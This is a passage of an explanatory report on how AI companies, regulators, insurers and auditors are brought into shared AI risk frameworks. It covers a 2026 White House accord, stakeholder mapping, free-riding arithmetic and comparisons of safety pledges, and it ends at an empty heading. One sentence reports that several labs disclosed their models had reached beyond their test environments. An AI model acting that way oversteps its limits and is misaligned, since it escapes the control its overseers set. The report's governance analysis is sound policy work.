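# Building coalitions for AI risk governance: how companies, regulators, insurers and others are brought into shared frameworks and kept there

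## What a shared AI risk framework is and who has to take part

A shared risk framework is a common text, such as a pledge, a code or a standard, in which several organisations set out how they will identify and reduce the risks of AI systems. President Donald Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House on September 29, 2026, and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page framework there, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also came to the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan reported in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026).

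*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signers agreed on. First, a company that trains and deploys the most capable models should monitor what they can do, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other people's systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should read the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. As signed, the accord had no penalties or timeline. The six companies already followed several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), so signing required little change from them.

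A stakeholder is anyone who can affect how AI risk is managed or who is affected by that risk. Microsoft and Amazon are stakeholders in the accord even though they didn't sign it, as are a hospital that buys a model and a patient whose scan it analyzes. The convener is the person or body that brings the parties together and runs the process. Trump and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta shared that role in September, when Trump hosted the lunch and Zuckerberg had drafted the text. All six signatories are companies that build models or the chips to run them. No insurer, auditor or consumer group signed, although the third layer cannot work without auditors.

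Absences also matter because, if the signers' precautions make the public trust AI more, a company that stayed out gains from that trust without spending anything on precautions of its own. Economists call this free riding, and a framework that permits too much of it gives its members a reason to leave.

### What each party controls

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, control those models and most of the knowledge of how they behave. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, points out that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test such models and rely on what developers report or on access that developers choose to grant. Developers depend on chipmakers and on the owners of large data centres. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the biggest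 data centre owners, which is much of the reason their missing signatures are notable.

Companies that deploy AI build someone else's model into a product or a workplace. They decide what the model can access or control (customer records, payments, a building's door locks) and are often the first to see it fail, so developers need them to learn how a model behaves outside the laboratory. Saunders-Medina (2025), in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises an October 2024 panel at the research organisation RAND where participants proposed dividing liability for harm among developers, deployers and end users. This would give deployers a direct interest in what any framework requires of developers.

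Only regulators and legislators can bind a company that refuses to take part, but they lack most other resources. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the €1 billion that the EU allotted to implement and enforce its AI Act with an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026. The comparison is loose, because capital spending pays for buildings and chips that a regulator doesn't need on that scale, but the gap is wide enough to explain why governments so often ask companies for help with the rules.

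Insurers decide whether a company can pass on the cost of an AI failure, and at what price. They can make cover conditional on documentation, testing and monitoring, and so demand precautions that no statute requires. The RAND panel thought insurers "uniquely positioned" to do this. One of its four panellists was a vice president of an insurers' trade association, and the panel discussed what insurers could do more than what they had measurably done.

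An external auditor is an outside firm that checks whether a company's stated controls exist and work. It gives outsiders a verdict they can believe, but only to the extent that the auditor is competent and independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a loophole in the White House accord, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

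Corporate customers control revenue and can write conditions into a purchase contract long before a legislature acts. Zuckerberg said the companies in the accord wanted to give the American people "and our customers" confidence in the technology, as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Customers have also helped write a framework. The startup AIUC developed AIUC-1, a standard for auditing AI systems, with advice from several AI companies and, according to Deutscher, more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 firms.

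AI companies need investors' money to train frontier models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in the week of the accord. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Investors therefore have leverage over these companies and have been warned of the risks, though such a warning also protects the company that gives it.

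Civil society groups and the people AI affects have first-hand evidence of harm. They can also sue, vote and credibly call a process illegitimate, though they have no model, budget or insurance policy to withhold. The cases before the RAND panel included a family's lawsuit in Florida over a chatbot that allegedly gave no warning when a user spoke of suicide. Groups also press to join processes that exclude them. Three weeks before the accord, advocates sent the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking Trump to publish the framework the federal government uses to review frontier models. Without such outsiders, a framework is more vulnerable to capture, meaning control of the process by the parties it is meant to constrain.

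### Four forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form | What the parties do | AI example | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Declare a shared view without promising particular actions | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the risks of frontier AI | Any government; one that signs and then does nothing has broken no specific promise |
| Voluntary commitment | Make a public promise that no law obliges them to make | The White House accord of September 2026 | Any company, and a signer can later walk away without legal penalty |
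| Standard or code of practice | Adopt requirements detailed enough for an outsider to check | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 | Any developer, but one that sells in the EU must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
| Law | Comply or face penalties | The EU AI Act of 2024 | No company that wants to sell in the EU; governments and legislators can refuse before adoption |

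The ranking by binding force is rough, especially in the third row. Signing a code of practice is voluntary, but the code shows one way to meet a legal duty, which gives it some of the law's force. Even so, Wilkinson and colleagues describe the EU code as highly contested, non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure. A standard may have no such law behind it. An American company can generally ignore the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without penalty, and AIUC-1 binds a company only if someone the company needs, such as a large customer or an insurer, insists on it. A standard that is insisted on in this way may change companies' behaviour more than a statute with no inspectors to enforce it.

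Laws vary in strength too. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models before it passed. In the United States, a president can impose duties by executive order much faster than through legislation, but the next president can quickly remove them.

### The main efforts since 2016

- **September 2016:** Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brought in civil society groups and later lost some of them.
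- **January 2023:** NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.
- **July 2023:** Seven companies, Microsoft and Amazon among them, made voluntary commitments on testing and security at President Joe Biden's White House.
- **July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.
- **October 2023:** Biden signed an executive order under which developers of the most powerful models had to report safety test results to the government.
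- **November 2023:** Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act entered into force, with its duties to apply in stages.
- **January 2025:** Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his term.
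- **July 2025:** The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the product of a drafting process with hundreds of participants.
- **2025:** AIUC released AIUC-1.
- **June 2026:** Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, a step that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as a full circle in 17 months.
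- **September 2026:** Six companies signed the White House accord.

Microsoft and Amazon are founders and signers of frameworks near the top of that list but are absent from those at the bottom. A company's willingness to join one framework is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will join the next.

### Do voluntary coalitions lead to law or delay it?

The signers of the accord disagreed about what they had signed. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks, as Basu describes it, treated the job as done.

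People who favour starting with voluntary coalitions argue that a legislator in 2026 has little idea what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, what it costs or who is competent to carry one out. They expect companies and auditors to know after two years of doing the work, and a law can then require practices that work. Participants in the RAND panel added that a prescriptive law may lock in assumptions about AI that soon go out of date. There is some historical support for preparing first. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, and concluded that governments do best after a crisis when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They chose the three cases for their variety and not to test company pledges, so the finding supports preparation in general. A pledge counts as preparation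 only if it produces something lasting, such as trained auditors or a working system for reporting incidents.

The opposing argument is that the accord relieved pressure that might otherwise have produced a law, and gave the companies credit for acting while they kept the right to stop. It came after a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Governments mostly find the will to regulate just after something has gone wrong, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that these opportunities pass as attention moves on. They also expect that if the world waits for voluntary restraint, governance will come too late or not at all.

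Critics can also point to the administration's other policies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order to shield AI developers from differing state laws. The administration has also proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. If Congress agreed, AI governance would have to rely much more on voluntary commitments.

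The record since 2016 does not clearly support either side. In the United States, an order with binding reporting duties came three months after the pledges of July 2023, which suggests that voluntary practice can become law, but the order was revoked in January 2025. In Europe, legislators passed the AI Act first, and the code followed to explain how to comply with it. Nobody can observe what law Congress would have passed in 2026 without the accord. Given an administration this openly opposed to new regulation, Congress may well have passed none, in which case the accord delayed nothing. The charge of delay is stronger where a bill was already close to passing when the companies offered a pledge in its place.

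## Deciding whom to approach, what to ask and what to offer

Conveners seldom have time to approach everyone who could affect an AI risk framework, so they have to work out early whose refusal would make it fail. Planners in government and business use stakeholder mapping for this. In *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, a standard guide, Bryson (2004) argues that a good map helps planners frame a problem so that its solution is both technically feasible and politically acceptable.

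### How to map stakeholders

The published guides differ in detail, but a convener can combine them into one sequence.

1. Write down what the framework should change, and in which AI systems. A framework to stop models from breaking into other companies' networks needs different members from one about chatbots and teenagers.
2. List everyone who can affect that result or who would suffer if it failed. ODI, a British think tank on international development, suggests a brainstorm by six to eight people with varied perspectives, and a list that leaves nobody out.
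3. Record what each party controls, what it wants and what it will do if there is no agreement. A developer that is comfortable without a framework needs a better offer than one that expects a harsh law.
4. Place the parties on a grid of power against interest. EcoShape's *Stakeholder analysis*, a guide from a Dutch network that plans water projects, uses such a grid to choose a different approach for each group. A powerful party with little interest needs a reason to care, and a weak party with a strong interest needs a way into the room.
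5. Draw the relationships: who buys from whom, who owes whom a favour, who tends to follow whose lead.
6. Decide who must take part. Bryson's rule, as EcoShape reports it, is to involve people who have information that the convener cannot get otherwise, or whose participation the plan needs in order to work. Auditors pass on both counts for any framework that requires outside audits.
7. Repeat the exercise as the project changes.

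*Stakeholder Engagement Process*, written by Britain's Alan Turing Institute for teams building AI systems, recommends that team members consider how their own education, income and workplace affect whom they think of. A group of people from AI companies will probably list every large developer and forget the tenants whom landlords screen with AI models. The guide also recommends writing down what the team hopes to get from each group, because consultation without a stated aim easily turns into public relations.

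### Power, legitimacy and urgency

A full map may list a hundred parties. The best-known test for ranking them comes from a 1997 article by the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood. A party has power if it can get others to do what they otherwise would not, by force, money or standing. It has legitimacy if people generally see its claim as proper. Its claim has urgency if delay would be harmful and the matter is important to it. A party with all three gets the most attention, a party with two gets some, and a party with one gets little. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) charts the field of research that grew up around the test.

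Here is how five parties might look to a convener who wants to turn the White House accord into something an auditor could check:

| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: it controls frontier models | Yes: it signed the accord | Yes: it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors that week | High |
| Microsoft | Yes: it owns much of the computing capacity | Yes: it helped to found earlier frameworks | No: it went to the lunch and pressed no claim | Medium |
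| AIUC | Little: its standard binds a company only if a customer or insurer insists | Yes: executives of many large firms advised on it | Yes: it is a startup that needs companies to adopt the standard | Medium |
| The Chinese government | Yes: China and the United States dominate AI development | Little, in Washington | None on an American accord | Low |
| The Florida family that sued over a chatbot, as it stood before the lawsuit | No | Yes | No: it did not yet know of any harm | Low |

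The test works well for the first three. It also suggests a remedy for Microsoft, since a convener can create urgency, for instance by finding large customers who want Microsoft to sign. China's low rank is right for a domestic accord but would be a serious mistake in an international one. An international convener would rank China higher and would also change the request, because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

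The test ranks the family too low when a framework could still have prevented the harm, because at that point the family had only legitimacy. Once it sued, it also had the power of a court and a pressing claim, and any company lawyer would have given it higher priority. The test measures how much attention managers are likely to pay to a party, which is a poor guide to how much that party stands to lose. The Turing Institute's definition of a stakeholder includes vulnerability as well as power, and a convener can do the same by adding a fourth column for exposure to harm.

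### Why companies that agree may still refuse

Suppose the convener has chosen six companies and persuaded all of them that a precaution is worthwhile. They may still refuse to take it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) showed that people who share an interest, and even agree completely on how to pursue it, will often not act on it, because each benefits from the others' efforts anyway.

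In an example with invented numbers, each of the six companies can thoroughly test every new model before release. Testing costs a company 10 and is worth 4 to each of the six, including the company that pays, because fewer accidents increase public trust in all of them. A company that tests alone therefore loses 6. If all six test, each gets 24 for its 10, a net gain of 14. If five test and one refuses, the one that refuses gets 20 and pays nothing.

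| Other companies that act | Gain to a company that acts | Gain to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 |

In every row, a company is exactly 6 better off refusing, because it saves the 10 that the precaution costs and gives up only the 4 it would get back from its own effort. So each company refuses, whatever it expects the others to do, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 14 it would have had if all six had taken the precaution. Better evidence about the danger will not help unless it changes these numbers.

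Olson sorted groups by how badly they suffer from this. In a "privileged" group, at least one member values the result enough to provide all of it alone. If one of the six had so much to lose from an accident that its own precaution was worth 12 to it, it would act alone and the rest would benefit. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The six in the example form an "intermediate" group. None will act alone, but they are few enough to notice who is shirking, so they may or may not cooperate. The thousands of companies that deploy AI are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices one more refusal. Olson thought such a group could act only under coercion or with some separate reward for each member. He also thought social pressure could reach its members only if they first formed small local or specialist groups that then federated. This is a reason for a convener to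 approach hospitals or banks through their associations.

### Members-only benefits

Olson's remedy was a "selective incentive", which goes only to those who contribute, such as a benefit reserved for companies that join the framework. In the example, the benefit has to be worth more than 6. With a benefit of 7, a company that acts alone gains 1 instead of losing 6, and a company that joins five others gains 21, compared with 20 if it refuses. Every company now does better by joining, whatever the others do. A penalty of 7 on companies that refuse would have the same effect.

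The benefit does not have to cover the full cost of 10, which helps a convener with little to give. If the six pay one another, they are no better off as a group, so a convener looks for benefits that outsiders can supply, such as insurance cover, access to customers or legal protection. The convener must also be able to withhold the benefit from non-members. Early warnings about dangerous model behaviour would be valuable to members and easy to share, but they make a poor members-only benefit because everyone suffers if an outsider's model fails for lack of a warning.

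The best-documented success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. India at first refused to join and planned to expand production. It signed in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and members had promised to help pay for the phase-out (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

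The economist Scott Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a sanction often hurts those who impose it, and that nobody believes a threat that would hurt its makers too much. He also thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, not against those who stay out for other reasons. A small developer that cannot afford an audit is not free riding in the way that a large one is, and the Montreal payments to poorer countries suggest helping with the cost before penalising absence. The ozone treaty was also an unusually easy case. Barrett writes in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) that the ban was worth so much to each industrial country that it would have wanted one even if no other country followed. In the example, that would mean a precaution worth more than 10 to the company that takes it.

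### Minimum participation clauses

A convener with no benefit to offer can try a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only when enough parties have joined. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties do little when many countries are involved and no outside power can enforce them. Barrett's 1998 paper has a simpler version of the theory, which fits the six companies.

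If the threshold is three and three companies sign, each signer pays 10 and gets 12, for a gain of 2, while the three outsiders each get 12 without paying. The agreement is stable because no company would gain by leaving or joining. If a signer left, the deal would lapse and that company's gain would fall from 2 to 0. A fourth signer would get 16 and pay 10, so its gain would fall from 12 to 6. But the six companies together gain only 42, compared with 84 if all took the precaution.

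With a threshold of six, any refusal ends the deal and leaves the refuser with 0 instead of 14, so all six companies should sign if they believe the others would carry out the threat to abandon the precaution. But if one refuses, the other five gain 10 each by going ahead without it and nothing by giving up. A company that expects them to go ahead also expects to collect 20 by refusing. The same incentive to refuse exists with five companies and then with four, because the remaining companies would still gain by going ahead, 6 each if four remain and 2 each if three remain. It ends at three, because two companies that went ahead would each lose 2 and so would give up. Barrett's general rule is that the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of the precaution divided by its value to each party. Here that ratio is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5, so the stable number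 is three.

Discouragingly, the rule implies that full participation is easiest to sustain when there is least to gain from it. If the precaution were worth only 2 to each company, the stable number would be six, because five companies that went ahead would only break even. All six would sign, and each would gain 2.

The IPCC's *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of a 2001 assessment by the United Nations panel on climate change, says that the threat to abandon a deal is not credible in the vast majority of cases. It adds that treaties usually end up with more members than their minimum-participation clauses require, which suggests that the clauses serve another purpose, most likely coordination. A company can sign early without fear of being the only one bound, because its duty does not begin until others have signed too.

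A membership threshold is more useful when a members-only benefit grows with membership, as access to a market does. Suppose each member gains 2 from every other member. A company that joins three others gains 6, which only cancels the advantage of refusing, but one that joins four others gains 8. A company is therefore better off joining if it expects at least four other members and staying out if it expects fewer than three. A threshold of five removes the worry about ending up in too small a group, and once five have joined, a sixth company also benefits from joining.

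In experiments, minimum participation clauses have worked better than theory predicts in one situation and worse in another. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports experiments in which players voted on a threshold and then chose whether to join. The clause worked very well when the best result required everyone to join. When it required only some of the players, they often blocked agreements that would have made them money, apparently because others would have got a free ride. Three companies offered 2 each while their rivals collect 12 may therefore refuse, and a threshold of six may hold because five angry companies would rather lose 10 than reward the sixth. It is unknown how closely boards of directors behave like players in an experiment, but the White House accord did go ahead without Microsoft and Amazon.

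### A broad, shallow agreement or a narrow, demanding one

The more a convener asks for, the fewer companies will agree. Nearly all will promise to take safety seriously, but few will accept an outside audit before every release.

A long list of signatures can hide free riding. As Barrett explains in the paper on the international commons, when everyone must agree, the parties may settle on duties so light that nobody gains by staying out, so each provides too little. Compliance will then look excellent because the duties are easy to meet. The White House accord may have had this problem, since it left its signers to police themselves, and its membership was not especially broad either.

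In the example, three companies that take the full precaution produce a total gain of 42. A lighter measure adopted by all six does better only if each company gains more than 7, which is half of what each would gain if all six took the full precaution. A test that catches most of the dangerous failures at a third of the cost might achieve this, but a published statement of principles would not.

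Barrett favours a broad agreement where each extra member lowers the total cost of the work. That could apply to auditing, since more members would create demand for more trained auditors and share the cost of developing tests. A broad agreement also removes companies' excuse that a rival will undercut them. There is a better case for a stricter agreement with fewer members where a handful of companies create most of the risk, as with the most capable models, or where nobody yet knows which precautions work and a few willing companies can find out. Its weakness is leakage, the shift of business to companies outside the agreement. If customers move to a developer with looser controls, the members lose revenue and the risk remains.

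A framework can start with a few members and add more later. The Montreal Protocol's members renegotiated it several times in its first decade. This approach is usually better for AI if the founders decide at the start what later members will get for joining. Otherwise, staying out will continue to look better than joining. Starting with light duties and adding heavier ones later is harder, since every company that joined for the light duties can object.

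### The order of recruitment

Negotiators often advise getting allies on board first. *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives a counterexample. When the United States built a coalition against Iraq in 1990, Israel was its strongest ally in the region, but Israel's membership might have kept Arab states out. American diplomats deliberately left Israel out and started with other countries. The convener of an AI coalition may have a similar problem with a company if its rivals would see any framework it joined first as that company's project.

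The article recommends mapping backward, a method from James Sebenius of Harvard Business School. The convener starts with the party that is hardest to persuade and asks whose prior agreement would make it most likely to say yes. The convener then asks the same about those parties, until the chain reaches someone the convener can call today. For example, if Microsoft is the hardest to persuade, it might respond to a dozen of its largest corporate customers, and they might want a standard that their insurers accept. The convener would then call an insurer first, even though an insurer would not top a list ranked by power over AI models.

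Recruiting rivals together means that no company has to take on the burden first while the others watch. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the White House accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Stan, and the six companies signed at a single lunch. Barrett's model gives some support for recruiting them together. When parties in the model choose one after another, the early ones stay out and leave the last few to sustain the agreement, so in the example the first three companies asked would refuse. However, rivals in one room tend to settle on what the least willing will accept, and competition law limits what they may agree on.

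Starting with the leader works if the others follow its example or buy its products. Reisinger and Münster, in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, analyse a party that bargains with two others in turn and find that the total gain is highest when it deals with the stronger one first. They also find that it often prefers the opposite order when each deal benefits the party outside it, as a safety precaution does. A convener who begins with small, friendly companies may therefore be making the early talks easier but achieving less overall. But the leader's refusal would be a public setback, and the leader may agree only if it can write the text to suit itself. The model covers only two parties and one form of bargaining, so it is only a reason to consider approaching the leader first.

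A convener that recruits customers first can offer developers access to committed buyers, which may persuade them to join when a plea for responsibility would not. AIUC did something similar when it brought in executives of large firms to advise on its standard. But customers mainly want protection from harm to themselves. A bank will insist that a chatbot keep account details private, but is less likely to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Customers are therefore the best place to start for precautions that protect them, but for precautions against harm to others, a convener will probably need to bring the leading developers together, with a government taking part.

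### What else moves companies

A company that joins can keep the gains to its own reputation, but free riders share any gains to the reputation of the whole industry. The public confidence that Zuckerberg hoped for therefore gives a company a reason to sign the accord only to the extent that the public credits the signers by name. Six chief executives at one table are also a small enough group for social pressure to work. Olson argued that members can reward contributors with prestige and friendship and shun those who don't contribute, but mostly in groups small enough for members to know one another.

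The same division applies to fear of regulation. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If voluntary action prevents a harsh law, companies that refused to join escape it too, so fear of the law gives a company a reason to join only if its own refusal would make the law noticeably more likely. Suppose the law would cost a company 30 and refusing saves it 6. It should join if refusing would raise the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points. One of six famous companies could plausibly have that much effect, but one of several thousand deployers could not.

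A company's staff can put it under pressure that its rivals do not face, but the effect may not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Some executives are also sincerely worried. If they count the harm that a precaution spares the public, and not only the benefit to the company, they may take it even if no other company does. Olson accepted that moral feeling could work in this way but declined to use it as an explanation, because nobody can prove what moved a particular person. A convener has a practical reason not to rely on it either, because a sincere executive can leave or lose an argument with investors. If the offer also benefits the company, the company will still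 have a reason to take part.

The model leaves out some things that make cooperation easier. It treats companies as identical, but one may value a precaution far more than another. Barrett built the model for states, which have no court above them, and warned against applying it freely to firms. Where cooperation is legal, firms can write it into a contract that a judge will enforce, though voluntary AI commitments have so far made little use of such contracts. The value of a precaution can also change suddenly. In the example, if a disaster raised that value from 4 to 11 for each company, they would all take the precaution without being asked.

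## Getting AI companies to sign

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence went from an idea to a signed text in less than ten days. In the week before the lunch, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to their conversation. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then discussed what principles the executives might put to Trump. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang canvassed the other guests.

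According to Stan, five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico much the same account, describing Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

Huang was well placed to canvass the other guests because most of their companies buy Nvidia's chips and few see Nvidia as a direct rival in selling AI models. The draft circulated early, so the executives could study it in private and only had to decide at the lunch whether to sign. Johnson's part matters because, as Speaker, he largely controls which bills reach the floor of the House. That makes him one of the people a company would most want to convince that a law is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that he offered anything in return.

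Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Trump also signed.

We can only guess why Microsoft and Amazon held back. They probably don't object to safety pledges in general, since both signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024 and Microsoft signed another in Paris six weeks after the lunch. They may have thought the accord concerned only the developers that rent their data centres, although both also train their own models and Nvidia, which is much better known for chips, did sign. Or they may have disliked a text written by a competitor. A convener would need to find out the reason before deciding whether to redraft the text or to persuade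 the companies that the subject concerns them.

### What the six companies promised

The signed page is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a close paraphrase that adds some detail to the four commitments: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls cover a model's alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) and its capabilities, both during training and after release. The internal team and the auditor both check whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The board committee hears from both the teams that run the controls and the people who check them.

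The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, and said they would keep these promises whether or not a law required it.

The auditor checks whether a company's controls work "as intended", meaning as the company designed them to work. An auditor could therefore approve weak controls that work as planned. To judge whether a model is safe enough, an auditor would need a limit on acceptable risk, and none of the four commitments contains one. They also don't require a company to delay a model, publish an audit or tell the government about an accident. Trump signed the page too, but it gives duties only to the companies.

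### From September's promises to December's dates

On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead this group, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A signer can leave the accord openly without penalty, but one that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would be taking a legal risk, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers.

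Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This went beyond the four commitments, although an instruction from a task force is not a legal duty.

The task force met the six companies on December 3, and they agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

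| Deadline | What each company will do | Part of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
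| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Board committee |

An outsider can now ask each company on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no, which was impossible under the September text. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and then wait a year for the first report.

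The order of the dates is also awkward. The auditors will arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check against. The board committees may meet the day those standards are due, when they will have plans to review but few results. The wording on the board meetings is also weaker. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committees meet. And because the standards are internal, each of the six companies could meet the January deadline with a different idea of the minimum.

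Officials and company leaders set the deadlines together, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for a frontier model, so the companies will probably turn to firms they already know.

### Three other pledges

Governments twice persuaded AI companies to sign safety pledges, at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On November 9, 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron got companies to sign another, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

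| Pledge | Signers | Notable absentees | What they promised | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; fifteen by that September; Apple in July 2024 | xAI; Apple for the first year | Eight promises, including testing by inside and outside experts before release, and protection of model weights | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Apple; most Chinese developers; Nvidia at first | To publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to hold back a model that could not be kept below them | Frameworks due by the next summit, in February 2025 |
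| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft and Amazon | Four layers of controls and checks, with no risk limits | None at first; since December 3, the end of December and the end of January |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada | Google and Meta; the United States and China | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no common risk limits | None |

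The Seoul text is the most demanding of the four. It is the only one in which companies said in advance that they might have to stop, and the only one that had a deadline from the start. The hosts tied the deadline to the next summit, where any company without a framework would have to explain itself in front of governments and rivals. But each company could set its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them very high. Later pledges did not build on the idea of thresholds for stopping. The accord is more exact than the Seoul text about who inside a company checks whom, but it does not address how much danger is too much.

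The 2023 commitments covered more subjects than the accord. Their signers also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and to study harms such as discrimination. They promised to test models before release, but said little about who would check the companies themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four. Google and Meta signed Trump's text in September but not Macron's in November, and Microsoft did the opposite. Both texts impose light duties and include outside testing, so the duties alone don't easily explain this pattern. The host probably made a difference. Google and Meta may also have objected to sharing alerts about incidents, which Trump's text does not mention.

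### Why they signed

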